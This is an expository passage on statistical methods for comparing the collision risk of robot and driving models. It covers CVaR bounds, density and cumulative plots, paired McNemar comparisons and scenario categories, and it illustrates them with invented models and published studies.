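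A study can use CVaR in training or planning without reporting it as a result. The robot-navigation study that labels its CVaR level 0.9 used CVaR in training, but reports average collision rates of 1.7% in simulation and 8.0% in the real world. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) reports the CVaR of its planners' scores, including on a toy driving task where fast roads carry a small risk of a heavily penalized crash. Its tasks were built so that the choice with the best average score differs from the one with the best CVaR, so they cannot show how often the two measures disagree in practice.

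### Bounds from a limited sample

A certifier would also want to know how far a model's true tail risk might exceed the measured figure. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive limits that hold whatever the shape of the distribution. They start from the largest of $N$ independently drawn values. Each draw has a chance of at most $1-\epsilon$ of falling below the quantile that marks the worst share $\epsilon$, so the largest value reaches that quantile with a probability of at least

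$$1-(1-\epsilon)^N .$$

With 149 draws and $\epsilon = 2\%$, this is 95%. To limit CVaR as well, the tester needs a ceiling $\ell$ that no value can exceed. If $M$ is the largest measured value and $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\alpha$, their bound simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} \le \left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\right)M + \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,\ell .$$

The formula uses the worst values the sample doesn't rule out. A share $\epsilon$ of cases could be as bad as the ceiling, and the rest of the worst share $\alpha$ could be as bad as $M$.

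Akella and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds without coming too close to one another. They calculated a bound from 149 runs and repeated this 50 times. Every bound was at least as high as the CVaR they estimated from 20,000 runs.

Collision rates can't exceed 100%, but a CVaR bound that relies on this limit is loose. Suppose a tester draws 149 scenarios and runs each one often enough to know its rate exactly. For the worst 10%, the bound is $0.8M + 20\%$, where $M$ is the highest measured rate. A's bound is 24.4%, although its true CVaR is 5.5%. B's bound is 68.3% if the sample includes a hard scenario and 20.3% if it doesn't. The 22% of samples with no hard scenario therefore make B look safer than A. With 1,497 scenarios, A's bound falls to 7.4%, but B's is still 61.2%, although its true CVaR is 6.4%, because the formula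 treats nearly all of the worst 10% as being as bad as the single worst scenario. A tighter bound has to use all the measured rates, as confidence bands around the whole cumulative distribution do.

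## The case for showing the whole distribution

A researcher who publishes only a CVaR has chosen what share of the test counts as the tail. Readers who would choose a different share can't calculate their figure from that CVaR, or from a mean, a percentile or a maximum. Some researchers therefore want papers to show the whole distribution, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer and decide how much weight to give the worst scenarios.

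Which robot model looks best can depend on how the results are summarized. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four learned models on a robot arm that moves objects such as batteries and towels from one bin to another. The study recorded how long each move took and treated an unrecoverable failure, such as an item lost outside the bins, as an infinite time. Three different models ranked first across four reasonable summaries of the same data.

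| Summary | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Share of moves finished within 30 seconds | GR00T |
| Average time per move, with a cap of 240 seconds | GR00T |
| Speed relative to a human operator, averaged over four kinds of object | OpenPI |
| Chance of finishing a move sooner than a human operator | ACT |

None of the study's tests could distinguish OpenPI from GR00T, but ACT differed from both. Compared with them, ACT finished more of its moves very quickly but took longer on average. Arkhangelskiy concludes that when two models' cumulative distributions cross like this, no single number is enough to compare them.

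A success rate can also hide large differences between starting conditions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) reports 25 runs for each of two shirt-folding models, five from each of five starting arrangements. One model succeeded in 72% of its runs and the other in 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, so in the ten runs from the other two, the first model succeeded three times and the second five times.

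### How to draw and read a density plot

Suppose that models A and B come from two training methods, and that a researcher has run each one from the same 1,000 scenarios often enough to know every collision rate accurately. To draw a density plot, the researcher centres a small bell-shaped curve, called a kernel, on each scenario's rate $p_i$. Adding up the 1,000 kernels and dividing by 1,000 gives one smooth curve for the model:

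$$\hat f_h(x) = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x-p_i}{h}\right), \qquad K(u) = \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the kernels. The total area under the curve is 1, and the share of scenarios with collision rates between two values is roughly the area under the curve between them, not the height of the curve at any point.

With a bandwidth of one percentage point, both models have a tall peak near zero, where most scenarios lie. A's curve has a second bump at 5.5%, a ninth as high as its main peak. B's second bump is at 60.4%. With real data, a group of moderately difficult scenarios often overlaps the easy ones and forms a shoulder, a flatter stretch on the side of the main peak.

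B's curve is higher than A's up to a collision rate of 1.4%, and A's is higher from there to 33%. The curves cross again at 33%, but both are too close to zero there for the crossing to be visible. The crossings don't show which model is safer, because any two different curves that each enclose an area of 1, as these do, must cross somewhere.

### What smoothing does to the picture

The bandwidth is the researcher's choice, and it can create or remove the features that readers look for.

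| Bandwidth | What A's harder 10% of scenarios look like | Where A and B first cross | Share of B's curve below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | A separate peak | 0.46% | 0% |
| 1 point | A separate bump | 1.4% | 34% |
| 1.5 points | A shoulder | 2.2% | 39% |
| 2 points | No visible feature | 2.3% | 42% |

A very small bandwidth works here only because all the scenarios in a group have exactly the same rate. In a real test, it would produce a separate spike for almost every unusual scenario.

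Both curves need the same bandwidth, so leaving the choice to software can make the comparison worse. A common default sets the bandwidth to the standard deviation of the rates multiplied by $N^{-1/5}$. With 1,000 scenarios, that is 0.4 points for A and 1.5 for B, because B's few extreme scenarios increase its standard deviation. A's peak near zero is then more than three times as tall as B's, even though B has more scenarios there.

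As the last column of the table shows, smoothing also puts part of the curve below zero, where collision rates are impossible, because a kernel centred on 0.4% extends to both sides. Cutting the plot off at zero hides that part but doesn't return its area to the rest of the curve. It is better to fold that part over, adding the height at −0.3% to the height at 0.3%, and so on. Smoothing also moves area towards higher collision rates. With a bandwidth of one percentage point, 27% of A's curve and 17% of B's lie above 1.4%, but A's collision rate exceeds 1.4% in only 10% of scenarios and B's in 1%.

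A third problem is that many measured rates are exactly zero. With 20 rollouts per scenario, B would have no collisions on about 91% of scenarios, and A on about 85%. A density curve can't represent a large share of scenarios at a single point, because it draws a spike there whose height doubles when the bandwidth is halved. It is clearer to print the share of scenarios without a collision as a number and draw the curve only for the rest.

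Even a careful density plot can fail to show B's tail. If every scenario gets the same kernel, the bump at 60.4% is 1/99 as high as the main peak, or one millimetre on a plot ten centimetres tall. If the rates of those ten scenarios were instead spread evenly between 30.4% and 90.4%, a bandwidth of one point would give ten separate bumps, each about 0.1 millimetres high, which is less than the thickness of the line used to draw them.

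### Two meanings of a violin plot

A violin plot is a density plot turned on its side and mirrored, so it is widest where values are most common. In robot learning papers, it may show either individual test results or possible values of one unknown success rate, and only the first kind can show a tail in the results.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses both kinds in the same figures. Its violins for task completion show the raw data, because a robot can finish any number of a task's steps and the average doesn't determine how the results are spread. Its violins for success rates show how uncertain the rate is. If a robot succeeds in $s$ of $n$ rollouts, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the violin has the shape of the distribution

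$$\mathrm{Beta}(s+1,\ n-s+1) .$$

One model never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, yet its violin appears to be centred above zero because of that starting assumption.

Several 2026 papers use violins of the second kind, including *When One Step Is Enough* (2026). Wu, Shah and colleagues explain in *Memory Without Curation* (2026) that their violins show uncertainty about the true success rate, "not variation across tasks". Their main model succeeded in 655 of 900 rollouts on nine simulated tasks, or 73%, and the formula gives a narrow violin, mostly between 70% and 76%. But the model's success rates on the individual tasks were all well outside that range: 6%, 31%, 35%, 84%, 99% and, on four tasks, 100%.

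Pooling can hide differences between training seeds too. *WarmPrior* (2026) combines 200 rollouts from each of three seeds into one violin plot and warns that this treats three different models as if they shared one success rate. It refers readers to its ordinary error bars for the variation between seeds.

If A and B each crashed ten times in 1,000 single rollouts, their violins of this kind would be identical, with 95% of the area between about 0.55% and 1.8%. More rollouts would narrow both violins towards a line at 1%. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) instead draws violins of values from individual test cases, which stay spread out no matter how many cases there are.

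### Plotting the share of scenarios above each rate

A cumulative plot avoids the problems of smoothing because it has no bandwidth. For tails, the most useful version shows the share of scenarios whose collision rate is higher than $x$, which is one minus the cumulative distribution:

$$S(x) = 1 - F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : p_i > x\} .$$

For A, this share is 100% at rates below 0.5%, 10% from 0.5% to 5.5%, and zero above 5.5%. For B, it is 100% below 0.4%, 1% from 0.4% to 60.4%, and zero above 60.4%.

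On an ordinary vertical axis, B's tail is still a line just above zero. A logarithmic axis makes the difference between A and B easy to see, because every tenfold drop takes up the same height. If the axis runs from 100% down to 0.1%, B's curve falls two-thirds of the way and then stays level across 60% of the plot's width, while A's curve falls a third of the way and ends at 5.5%.

Readers can also get the usual single-number summaries from the plot. The median is where the curve passes 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve on a linear axis. In percentage points, this area is $0.5 \times 100\% + 5 \times 10\%$ for A and $0.4 \times 100\% + 60 \times 1\%$ for B, so both means are one percentage point. CVaR is the part of the area below a height of $\alpha$, divided by $\alpha$.

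A logarithmic axis exaggerates the last few scenarios. The drop from two scenarios to one, which may be due to chance, looks as large as the drop from 200 to 100. The axis also has no zero, so the curve has to stop at the highest measured rate.

Driving researchers have plotted collision rates cumulatively since at least 2018. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018) simulated left turns at 73 real intersections around Ann Arbor, Michigan, where buildings and other cars blocked the view. It compared a planner that considered only visible vehicles with one that also allowed for hidden ones, testing both on the same 2,000 random traffic situations per intersection.

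| Collision rate across intersections | Visible vehicles only | Hidden vehicles too |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.40% | 1.45% |
| 95th percentile | 12.64% | 2.61% |

The improvement was larger at the dangerous intersections than at the typical one. With 2,000 runs, a rate of 5.4% has a standard error of only half a percentage point. But the 95th percentile is a less certain guide to other places, because it is the rate at a single intersection, the fourth worst of 73.

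*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a similar plot, called a performance profile. The paper is about research that tests a training method on many tasks, often Atari games, with only a few training runs on each. For every score, the profile shows the share of runs that scored higher, so a higher curve is better. A shaded band shows the uncertainty at each score, estimated by repeatedly resampling the runs.

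A profile can use the score of every run or the average score on each task. Agarwal and colleagues prefer individual runs, because averages of a few runs give a biased picture of how true performance varies. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) instead plots averages for 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks to supplement its medians.

Collision tests also have to use per-scenario averages, because a profile of individual rollouts would have just one step, at the height of the mean. With only a few rollouts per scenario, though, the averages can show a tail that isn't real.

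Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting the interquartile mean alongside the profile. It discards the best and worst quarters of the runs, and they chose it because a few extreme scores can't distort it. For collisions, though, the extreme scores are the ones that matter. The interquartile mean is 0.5% for A and 0.4% for B, but it leaves out the scenarios in which B crashes most of the time.

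### When one model is better at every rate

Sometimes the curves settle the comparison. One model stochastically dominates another if its share of scenarios above $x$ is never larger, whatever the value of $x$, and is smaller for at least one value:

$$S_1(x) \le S_2(x) \ \text{for all } x, \quad \text{with } S_1(x) < S_2(x) \ \text{for some } x .$$

Anyone who thinks a higher collision rate is worse should then prefer the first model, however much weight they give to the tail. But Agarwal and colleagues found that in benchmarks with many tasks, dominance is rare and profiles often cross several times.

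Neither A nor B dominates the other. The area under each curve is the model's mean, so a dominant model would have a lower mean, but A and B have equal means. B has fewer scenarios above any collision rate between 0.4% and 5.5%, and A has fewer above any rate from 5.5% to 60.4%. B is better for a reader who wants as few scenarios as possible above a 1% collision rate, since 1% of its scenarios exceed that rate, compared with 10% of A's. If the limit is 10%, A is better because none of its scenarios exceed it.

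Readers who dislike concentrated risk can still agree on A. They consider an extra percentage point of risk worse in a scenario that is already dangerous than in a safe one. They can compare models on that basis by averaging the amount by which each scenario's collision rate exceeds a limit $x$, counting scenarios below the limit as zero. This average equals the area under the curve to the right of $x$.

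| Limit | A | B | B after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 points | 1.00 points | 1.29 points |
| 1% | 0.45 points | 0.59 points | 0.29 points |
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.55 points | 0.25 points |
| 10% | 0 | 0.50 points | 0.20 points |

A's average excess is no larger than B's at any limit, so A must do less harm under every rule in which harm rises faster and faster with the collision rate. For example, if harm is proportional to the square of the rate, B does about eleven times as much harm as A.

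The retrained B has a collision rate of 30.2% on its worst 1% of scenarios and 1% on the rest. Its excess is smaller than A's at a limit of 1% but larger at a limit of 5%, so two people who both dislike concentrated risk could disagree about which model is better. The curves show exactly what they disagree about, but a regulator would still have to decide whose view to follow.

### How many scenarios a reliable curve needs

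A measured curve is only an estimate, and the true curve could be worse. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) calculate how much worse it could be for robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Researchers often test these robots with fewer than 50 rollouts. Earlier methods bounded single numbers such as the mean or CVaR, while theirs bounds the whole cumulative distribution.

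The method scores each rollout, with higher scores better, and plots the share of rollouts at or below each score. It then raises this curve by a fixed amount so that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the true curve lies on or below the raised one at every score at once. The raised curve is therefore the worst distribution consistent with the data.

This works for any shape of distribution, but the scores have to be independent and come from unchanging conditions. The scores are not independent if the tester continues until enough rollouts have gone well, and the conditions may change if testing runs through a sunset. Vincent and colleagues advise testers to decide in advance how many rollouts to run and what rule to use for choosing starting conditions.

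They tested the method on five simulated tasks. After training a model for each task, they changed some colours in the scene, which greatly reduced performance on two tasks and had little effect on the other three. For each task, they used 1,000 rollouts to estimate the true distribution and 4,000 to calculate 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts. About 95 of them should hold.

| Task | What changed | Large drop in performance? | Bounds on the success rate that held | Bounds on the whole curve that held |
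|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Can and floor | Yes | 97 | 95 |
| Lift | Cube | No | 94 | 97 |
| Square | Square | Yes | 90 | 91 |
| Tool hang | Wall | No | 97 | 96 |
| Transport | Cube and lid handle | No | 96 | 96 |

If the true figure were 95%, a result as low as 90 would occur about 3% of the time, so one such result among ten is unremarkable. Without the adjustment, the measured curves were too optimistic about half the time. The drawback of the bounds is that the lower bounds on the success rate were, on average, 8 to 12 percentage points below the true rate.

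Vincent and colleagues also tested a real robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when no other red object was in view, but in only 4 of 50 when there was one. At 95% confidence, its success rate was at least 64.1% in the first case and at least 3.5% in the second. Someone who needed a success rate of 60% could use the robot only when no other red object was in view. In a comparison of the robot models RT-2 and VC-1, the lower bound for RT-2 was above the upper bound for VC-1 in all three settings, so RT-2 was better in each.

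For collision rates, where lower is better, the cautious adjustment is to raise the share of scenarios above each rate. Vincent and colleagues calculate the smallest adjustment that works, but a simpler formula is almost as good for large samples. If a tester draws $N$ scenarios at random and accepts a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S(x) \le \hat S(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} \quad \text{for every } x ,$$

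where $\hat S$ is the measured curve. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3.0. The adjustment is then 0.17, or 17 percentage points, for 50 scenarios and 0.04 for 1,000. Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 15,000 scenarios.

B's tail is only 1% of scenarios, so a 4-point adjustment is much larger than the tail. After a test of 1,000 scenarios, the formula still allows for either model crashing every time on nearly 4% of scenarios. Extra rollouts of the same scenarios make each measured rate more accurate, but they don't reduce the adjustment, because the formula already assumes the rates are accurate.

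The whole curve doesn't always give a tighter limit on CVaR than the formula of Akella and colleagues, which uses only the highest measured rate. The limits below are calculated for the worst 10%, with 1,497 scenarios and measured shares that match the true ones.

| | True CVaR | Limit from the highest rate | Limit from the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 7.4% | 35% |
| B | 6.4% | 61% | 38% |

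The limit from the whole curve is better for B because it reflects that most of B's worst 10% are not dangerous. It is much worse for A because it allows for the model always crashing in 3.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.2% in the other formula.

A researcher may only want to know whether two curves differ at all. Arkhangelskiy uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The test usually detected the difference between ACT and each of the two leading models with 25 to 30 rollouts per kind of object, while comparisons of the share of moves finished within 30 or 60 seconds usually missed it.

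However, the test is poor at detecting tails. The largest gap between A and B is 99 percentage points, at any threshold between 0.4% and 0.5%, where nearly all of B's scenarios have collision rates below the threshold and none of A's do. That gap reflects a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in easy scenarios. B's tail produces a gap of one percentage point, and the test would give the same result without the tail.

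A tester who chooses a threshold beforehand needs far less data than one who compares the whole curves. Suppose the tester plans to count scenarios with a collision rate above 10%, and in a test of 1,000 scenarios B has ten and A has none. If such scenarios were equally likely for both models, the chance that all ten would belong to B would be about 1 in 1,000. Separating the two tails with bands around the whole curves would take about 74,000 scenarios. The tester can still publish the full curves for readers with other thresholds, as long as the paper identifies the planned comparison.

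Even a perfectly accurate curve does not show which scenarios have which collision rates. Two models could have identical curves even if one crashes at left turns and the other at pedestrian crossings.

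## The case for comparing models scenario by scenario

Imagine a third model, C, with exactly the same distribution of collision rates as B. The only difference is where it crashes.

| Scenarios | Number | B's collision rate | C's collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns across traffic | 10 | 60.4% | 0.4% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 10 | 0.4% | 60.4% |
| Everything else | 980 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

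B and C have the same mean, cumulative curve and CVaR at every level. But they endanger different people, and their engineers have different faults to fix. An operator whose routes avoid such left turns would do better with B. A car that used C for left turns and B at crossings would have a collision rate of 0.4% everywhere. Switching models would not help if both failed in the same ten scenarios.

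Some researchers therefore prefer paired comparisons, in which both models face the same scenarios and the analyst keeps each scenario's two results together.

### Three ways to show paired results

A scatter plot can show each scenario as a dot, with B's collision rate on the horizontal axis and C's on the vertical. Dots on the diagonal are scenarios where the two models have the same collision rate. Ten dots lie far to the right, ten lie near the top, and the other 980 overlap near the origin, so the plot needs shading or printed counts to show how many there are.

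A histogram of paired differences shows how much the rate changes in each scenario:

$$d_i = p_i^{C} - p_i^{B}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i = \bar p_C - \bar p_B .$$

For B and C, the histogram has a tall bar at zero and a small bar of ten scenarios 60 percentage points to each side, so the average difference is zero. The histogram puts a rise from 0 to 60% in the same bar as a rise from 40% to 100%, while the scatter plot shows them separately.

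If each model runs each scenario only once, four counts contain all the information: the number of scenarios where both models crash, neither crashes, only the old model crashes, and only the new model crashes. Replacing the old model avoids a collision in each scenario of the third kind and causes one in each of the fourth. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a similar measure for image classifiers, the negative flip rate, which is the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A new model can have a lower overall error rate and still make many errors that the old one didn't.

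### Collisions avoided and collisions caused

Amazon's drone delivery division used such a table to compare two rules for avoiding crewed aircraft. Both rules are geometric, but learned models could be compared the same way. The first rule steers the drone away from the point where the other aircraft is predicted to pass. The second accounts for cameras measuring direction much better than distance, which means the aircraft's possible positions lie close to a geometric plane, and steers the drone away from that plane.

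In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 encounters, running each one without a manoeuvre and with each rule. Without a manoeuvre, the drone had 980 collisions.

| Compared with no manoeuvre | Away from the point | Away from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 947 | 955 |
| Collisions caused | 48 | 9 |
| Collision either way | 33 | 25 |
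| No collision either way | 8,972 | 9,011 |
| Total collisions with the rule | 81 | 34 |

The usual summary is the risk ratio, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes it as an internationally accepted safety metric. The risk ratio is 8.3% for the first rule and 3.5% for the second. The table also shows that the second rule avoids only eight more collisions than the first but causes 39 fewer, so most of its advantage comes from not steering the drone into aircraft that would have missed it.

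The overall ratios depend heavily on hot-air balloons, which were involved in 566 of the 980 collisions. Both rules avoided all but one of these. Without balloons, the risk ratios are 19% and 8%. Callari and colleagues didn't weight the types of aircraft by how often drones meet them, so they recommend using the separate figures for other airspace.

Which rule is better also depends on how much room the drone has. In these results, the drone could move 30 metres in any direction across its path. When the vertical limit was 15 metres, the second rule did worse than the first, with a risk ratio of 12.7% compared with 8.8%, because it usually makes the drone climb or descend.

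### McNemar's test and resampling

A paired comparison can detect a difference that separate averages miss. Suppose a researcher runs an old model and a new model once each on the same 200 difficult scenarios.

| | New model crashes | New model doesn't crash |
|---|---|---|
| Old model crashes | 28 | 12 |
| Old model doesn't crash | 2 | 158 |

The old model crashes in 20% of scenarios and the new one in 15%. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 200 scenarios, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 19% of the time.

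McNemar's test ignores the 186 scenarios where the outcomes agree. If the models had the same mean collision rate, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{14}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{14} = \frac{2\,(1+14+91)}{16{,}384} \approx 0.013 .$$

*When One Step Is Enough* uses this exact formula when fewer than 25 outcomes differ and an approximation otherwise. In the drone study, 56 encounters ended in a collision only with the first rule and nine only with the second, which gives a p-value of two in a billion.

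The test compares only means, so it can't distinguish B from C. With one rollout per scenario, switching from B to C would avoid about ten crashes and cause about ten others. But rerunning B would also appear to avoid about six crashes and cause about six, because its crashes are partly random. Showing that B and C fail in different scenarios therefore requires several rollouts of each scenario.

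But McNemar's test treats repeated rollouts of one scenario as independent, which they are not. Researchers can instead resample whole scenarios, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw $N$ scenarios at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep all the rollouts of both models for each one. They then calculate the difference between the models' means and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval. In the example with 200 scenarios, the new model's crash rate is lower by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points under this interval.

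### How many changes are just chance

Even when a difference between two models is real, most of the individual changes behind it may be random. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that follows a particular person among similar-looking people. Further training by reinforcement learning made the robot follow people for longer but also raised its collision rate. In one matched pair of tests, 330 of 1,380 episodes ended differently after this training. There were 99 new collisions, while 48 earlier ones disappeared, a net increase of 51.

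Some of the 99 new collisions may not have been caused by the training. When Lyu and colleagues tested an unchanged model three times, tiny differences in the graphics processor's calculations changed many outcomes.

| | Before and after training | Two tests of one unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended differently | 24% | 22–25% |
| Episodes where a collision appeared or disappeared | 10.7% | 9–10% |
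| Change in the collision rate | +3.7 points | Up to 1.4 points |

The increase in the collision rate is larger than the differences between repeated tests, and it appeared in all five training runs. But simply repeating the test would change about as many episodes, so many of the 99 changes may be unrelated to the training. Only further rollouts of those episodes could show which changes the training caused.

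Lyu and colleagues' main proposal is a safety gate that slows the robot when a small neural network predicts a high risk of collision. The five training runs share the same 1,380 episodes, so they resampled whole episodes, keeping each one's five results together, rather than treating the 6,900 pairs as independent. When they tested the robot with and without the gate at the same time, the gate lowered the collision rate by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 4.7.

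Resampling doesn't correct for drift between test sessions. A version of the gate with a more realistic person detector seemed to reduce the collision rate by 1.1 points, and the interval excluded zero. But the researchers had tested the gated robot after the ungated one. When they ran both together, the reduction was 0.2 points and the interval included zero.

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use repeat runs as a placebo to test a system that takes over briefly when a robot arm gets stuck. On a hammering task, the system succeeded in 63.5% of the cases where the robot alone had failed. But the robot alone succeeded in 43.2% of those cases when it tried again, so the system accounts for only about 20 points. It still produced a net gain of 13.5 points over all attempts.

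Fixing the random numbers can remove this noise. When Sheng and colleagues did so, each of 100 test cases had the same outcome in all three repeats. They left the randomness in for their main tests because a robot in use would have it too.

### What named categories add

Many studies group scenarios by situation, such as a junction, a cut-in (another car moving into the lane ahead) or a pedestrian crossing, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from a list of scenario numbers.

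*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) uses such groups to explain a difference between two planners. Look replaced the learned planner in the driving model UniAD with a hand-written one, but kept UniAD's system for interpreting camera images. In 436 simulated scenarios, the average driving score rose from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The score rose by 18.8 points when a stationary car was in the way and by 17.8 with an oncoming car, but it did not rise when another car steered towards the model's own. The learned planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios and the hand-written one in 13. Both planners received the same interpretation of the images, so engineers know that the learned planner needs work on stationary cars.

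Grouping failures into categories can also reduce a long list of them to a manageable number of repairs. *SafePlanner* (2026) found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, traced them to 15 kinds of cause, and confirmed several diagnoses by fixing the problem. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) covers 29 types of scenario, but crosswalks and roundabouts account for 36% of one planner's rule violations. But fixing the failures in a rare category, like fixing rare software faults, does little for overall safety.

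An operator can also keep the car out of a category of scenarios that nobody can fix, such as B's worst 1%, but a category usually includes safe scenarios too. If the test contains 100 left turns across traffic, including B's ten bad scenarios, B's average collision rate on left turns is 6.4%, and banning them also excludes the 90 that B handles well. Another option is to combine models. *SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between a rule-based planner, which does badly when overtaking and around accidents, and a learned one, which is weaker with jaywalkers.

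A good result in a category doesn't prove that a model handles the danger, though. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models in open loop on real images with a pedestrian near the car's path. They then digitally removed the pedestrian and compared the planned paths. With the pedestrian visible, DiffusionDrive's plan changed from a collision to a safe pass in nine cases and from a safe pass to a collision in five. For SimLingo the counts were 21 and 30. Chance could explain the split for all six models. DiffusionDrive rarely hit pedestrians, mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as a human would.

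Altering a scenario can also confirm that a category causes the crashes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes 82 altered scenarios in which the car ahead brakes. One learned planner failed in 57% of them, compared with 14% of the original versions, and nearly all the added failures were collisions with the braking car.

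### Objections to categories

The choice of scenario categories can affect the result. A left turn over a pedestrian crossing could count as a junction scenario, a pedestrian scenario or both. A Waymo study of training methods groups scenarios by difficulty instead.

Dividing a test into parts can change which model scores highest. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) compared eight planners on simulated routes. When they scored each traffic scenario separately, TF++ had the highest driving score, at 55.9, compared with 53.0 for PlanT 2.0. On whole routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 75.1 and TF++ scored 53.6.

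One safeguard is to use categories that someone else defined for another purpose. The benchmark's traffic scenarios come from a US government list of situations that precede crashes. Software can also form the groups. *Dynasto* (2026) clusters failures by the sequence of events leading up to them, though its developers still had to decide which events to record.

A category average is also a mean, so a reader can't tell from B's 6.4% on left turns that only ten of them are dangerous. Narrower categories would reduce this problem, but they would contain fewer scenarios, so their rates would be noisier. If a model crashes once in 20 single-rollout scenarios, its measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. In Look's study, the standard error of the gain was 1.4 points over all scenarios and about 4 points for stationary or oncoming cars.

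Testing many categories also produces false findings. If two models are equally safe and a researcher compares them in 20 independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 categories each p-value has to be below 0.0025. In McNemar's test, this takes at least ten scenarios where the two models have different outcomes, all favouring the same model. Without the correction, six are enough. A category with fewer than ten crashes can't meet the corrected threshold, however large the true difference is.

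Studies differ in how they correct for multiple comparisons. Callari and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to their comparisons for three types of aircraft, and the second rule remained better for each. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests 14 robot models on the same 8,000 pairs of cases, corrects its comparisons between models but treats most breakdowns by category as descriptive. Sheng and colleagues made no correction and acknowledge that several of their smaller results would not remain statistically significant with one.

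If the researcher chose the categories after seeing where the models crashed, correcting for the number of published categories is not enough, and a suspicious category needs a new test. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) takes this approach with control policies for groups of robots, testing its shortlisted candidates on fresh scenarios and adjusting for the number of candidates. A candidate passes only if the lower bound on its success rate is no more than five points below that of the reference policy.

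## Whether looking at the tail changes which training method looks safer

A and B are invented models, and real training methods may not differ in this way. Researchers can keep ranking methods by the mean with little loss if the method with the lower mean collision rate nearly always has the lighter tail too. If it often has the heavier tail, a paper that reports only the mean may recommend the wrong method. Published results include examples of both, but most compare averages over groups of difficult scenarios, not per-trajectory collision rates.

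### Imitation and reinforcement learning at Waymo

The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo and Google. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested four ways of training a driving model. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains the model to give the same commands as the recorded driver. MGAIL also imitates recorded driving, but runs the model in simulation during training. A second network learns to tell the model's driving from the recordings, and the model learns to make the two indistinguishable. SAC is pure reinforcement learning, with no imitation. The method that Lu and colleagues propose, BC-SAC, combines imitation with reinforcement learning by maximizing

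$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] .$$

The left-hand term is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The right-hand term is larger when the model gives a higher probability to the command $a$ that the recorded driver chose in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The reward $R$ is negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and zero otherwise. The model learns everything else about good driving from the recordings. Lu and colleagues expected the reward to matter most in rare situations, where there is little to imitate.

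They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and trained every model from three seeds. The general test set has 10,000 segments. To build harder test sets, they used a "difficulty model" to score segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash there. The highest-scoring 1% form a test set of 1,200 segments. A failure is any segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

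| Training data | Method | Failures, general test set | Failures, hardest 1% | Distance covered, relative to the recorded car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | BC | 4.35% ± 0.27 | 9.74% ± 0.49 | 99% |
| Everything | MGAIL | 2.48% ± 0.29 | 7.28% ± 0.98 | 100% |
| Everything | SAC | 6.66% ± 0.44 | 5.29% ± 0.66 | 78% |
| Everything | BC-SAC | 3.35% ± 0.31 | 3.72% ± 0.62 | 95% |
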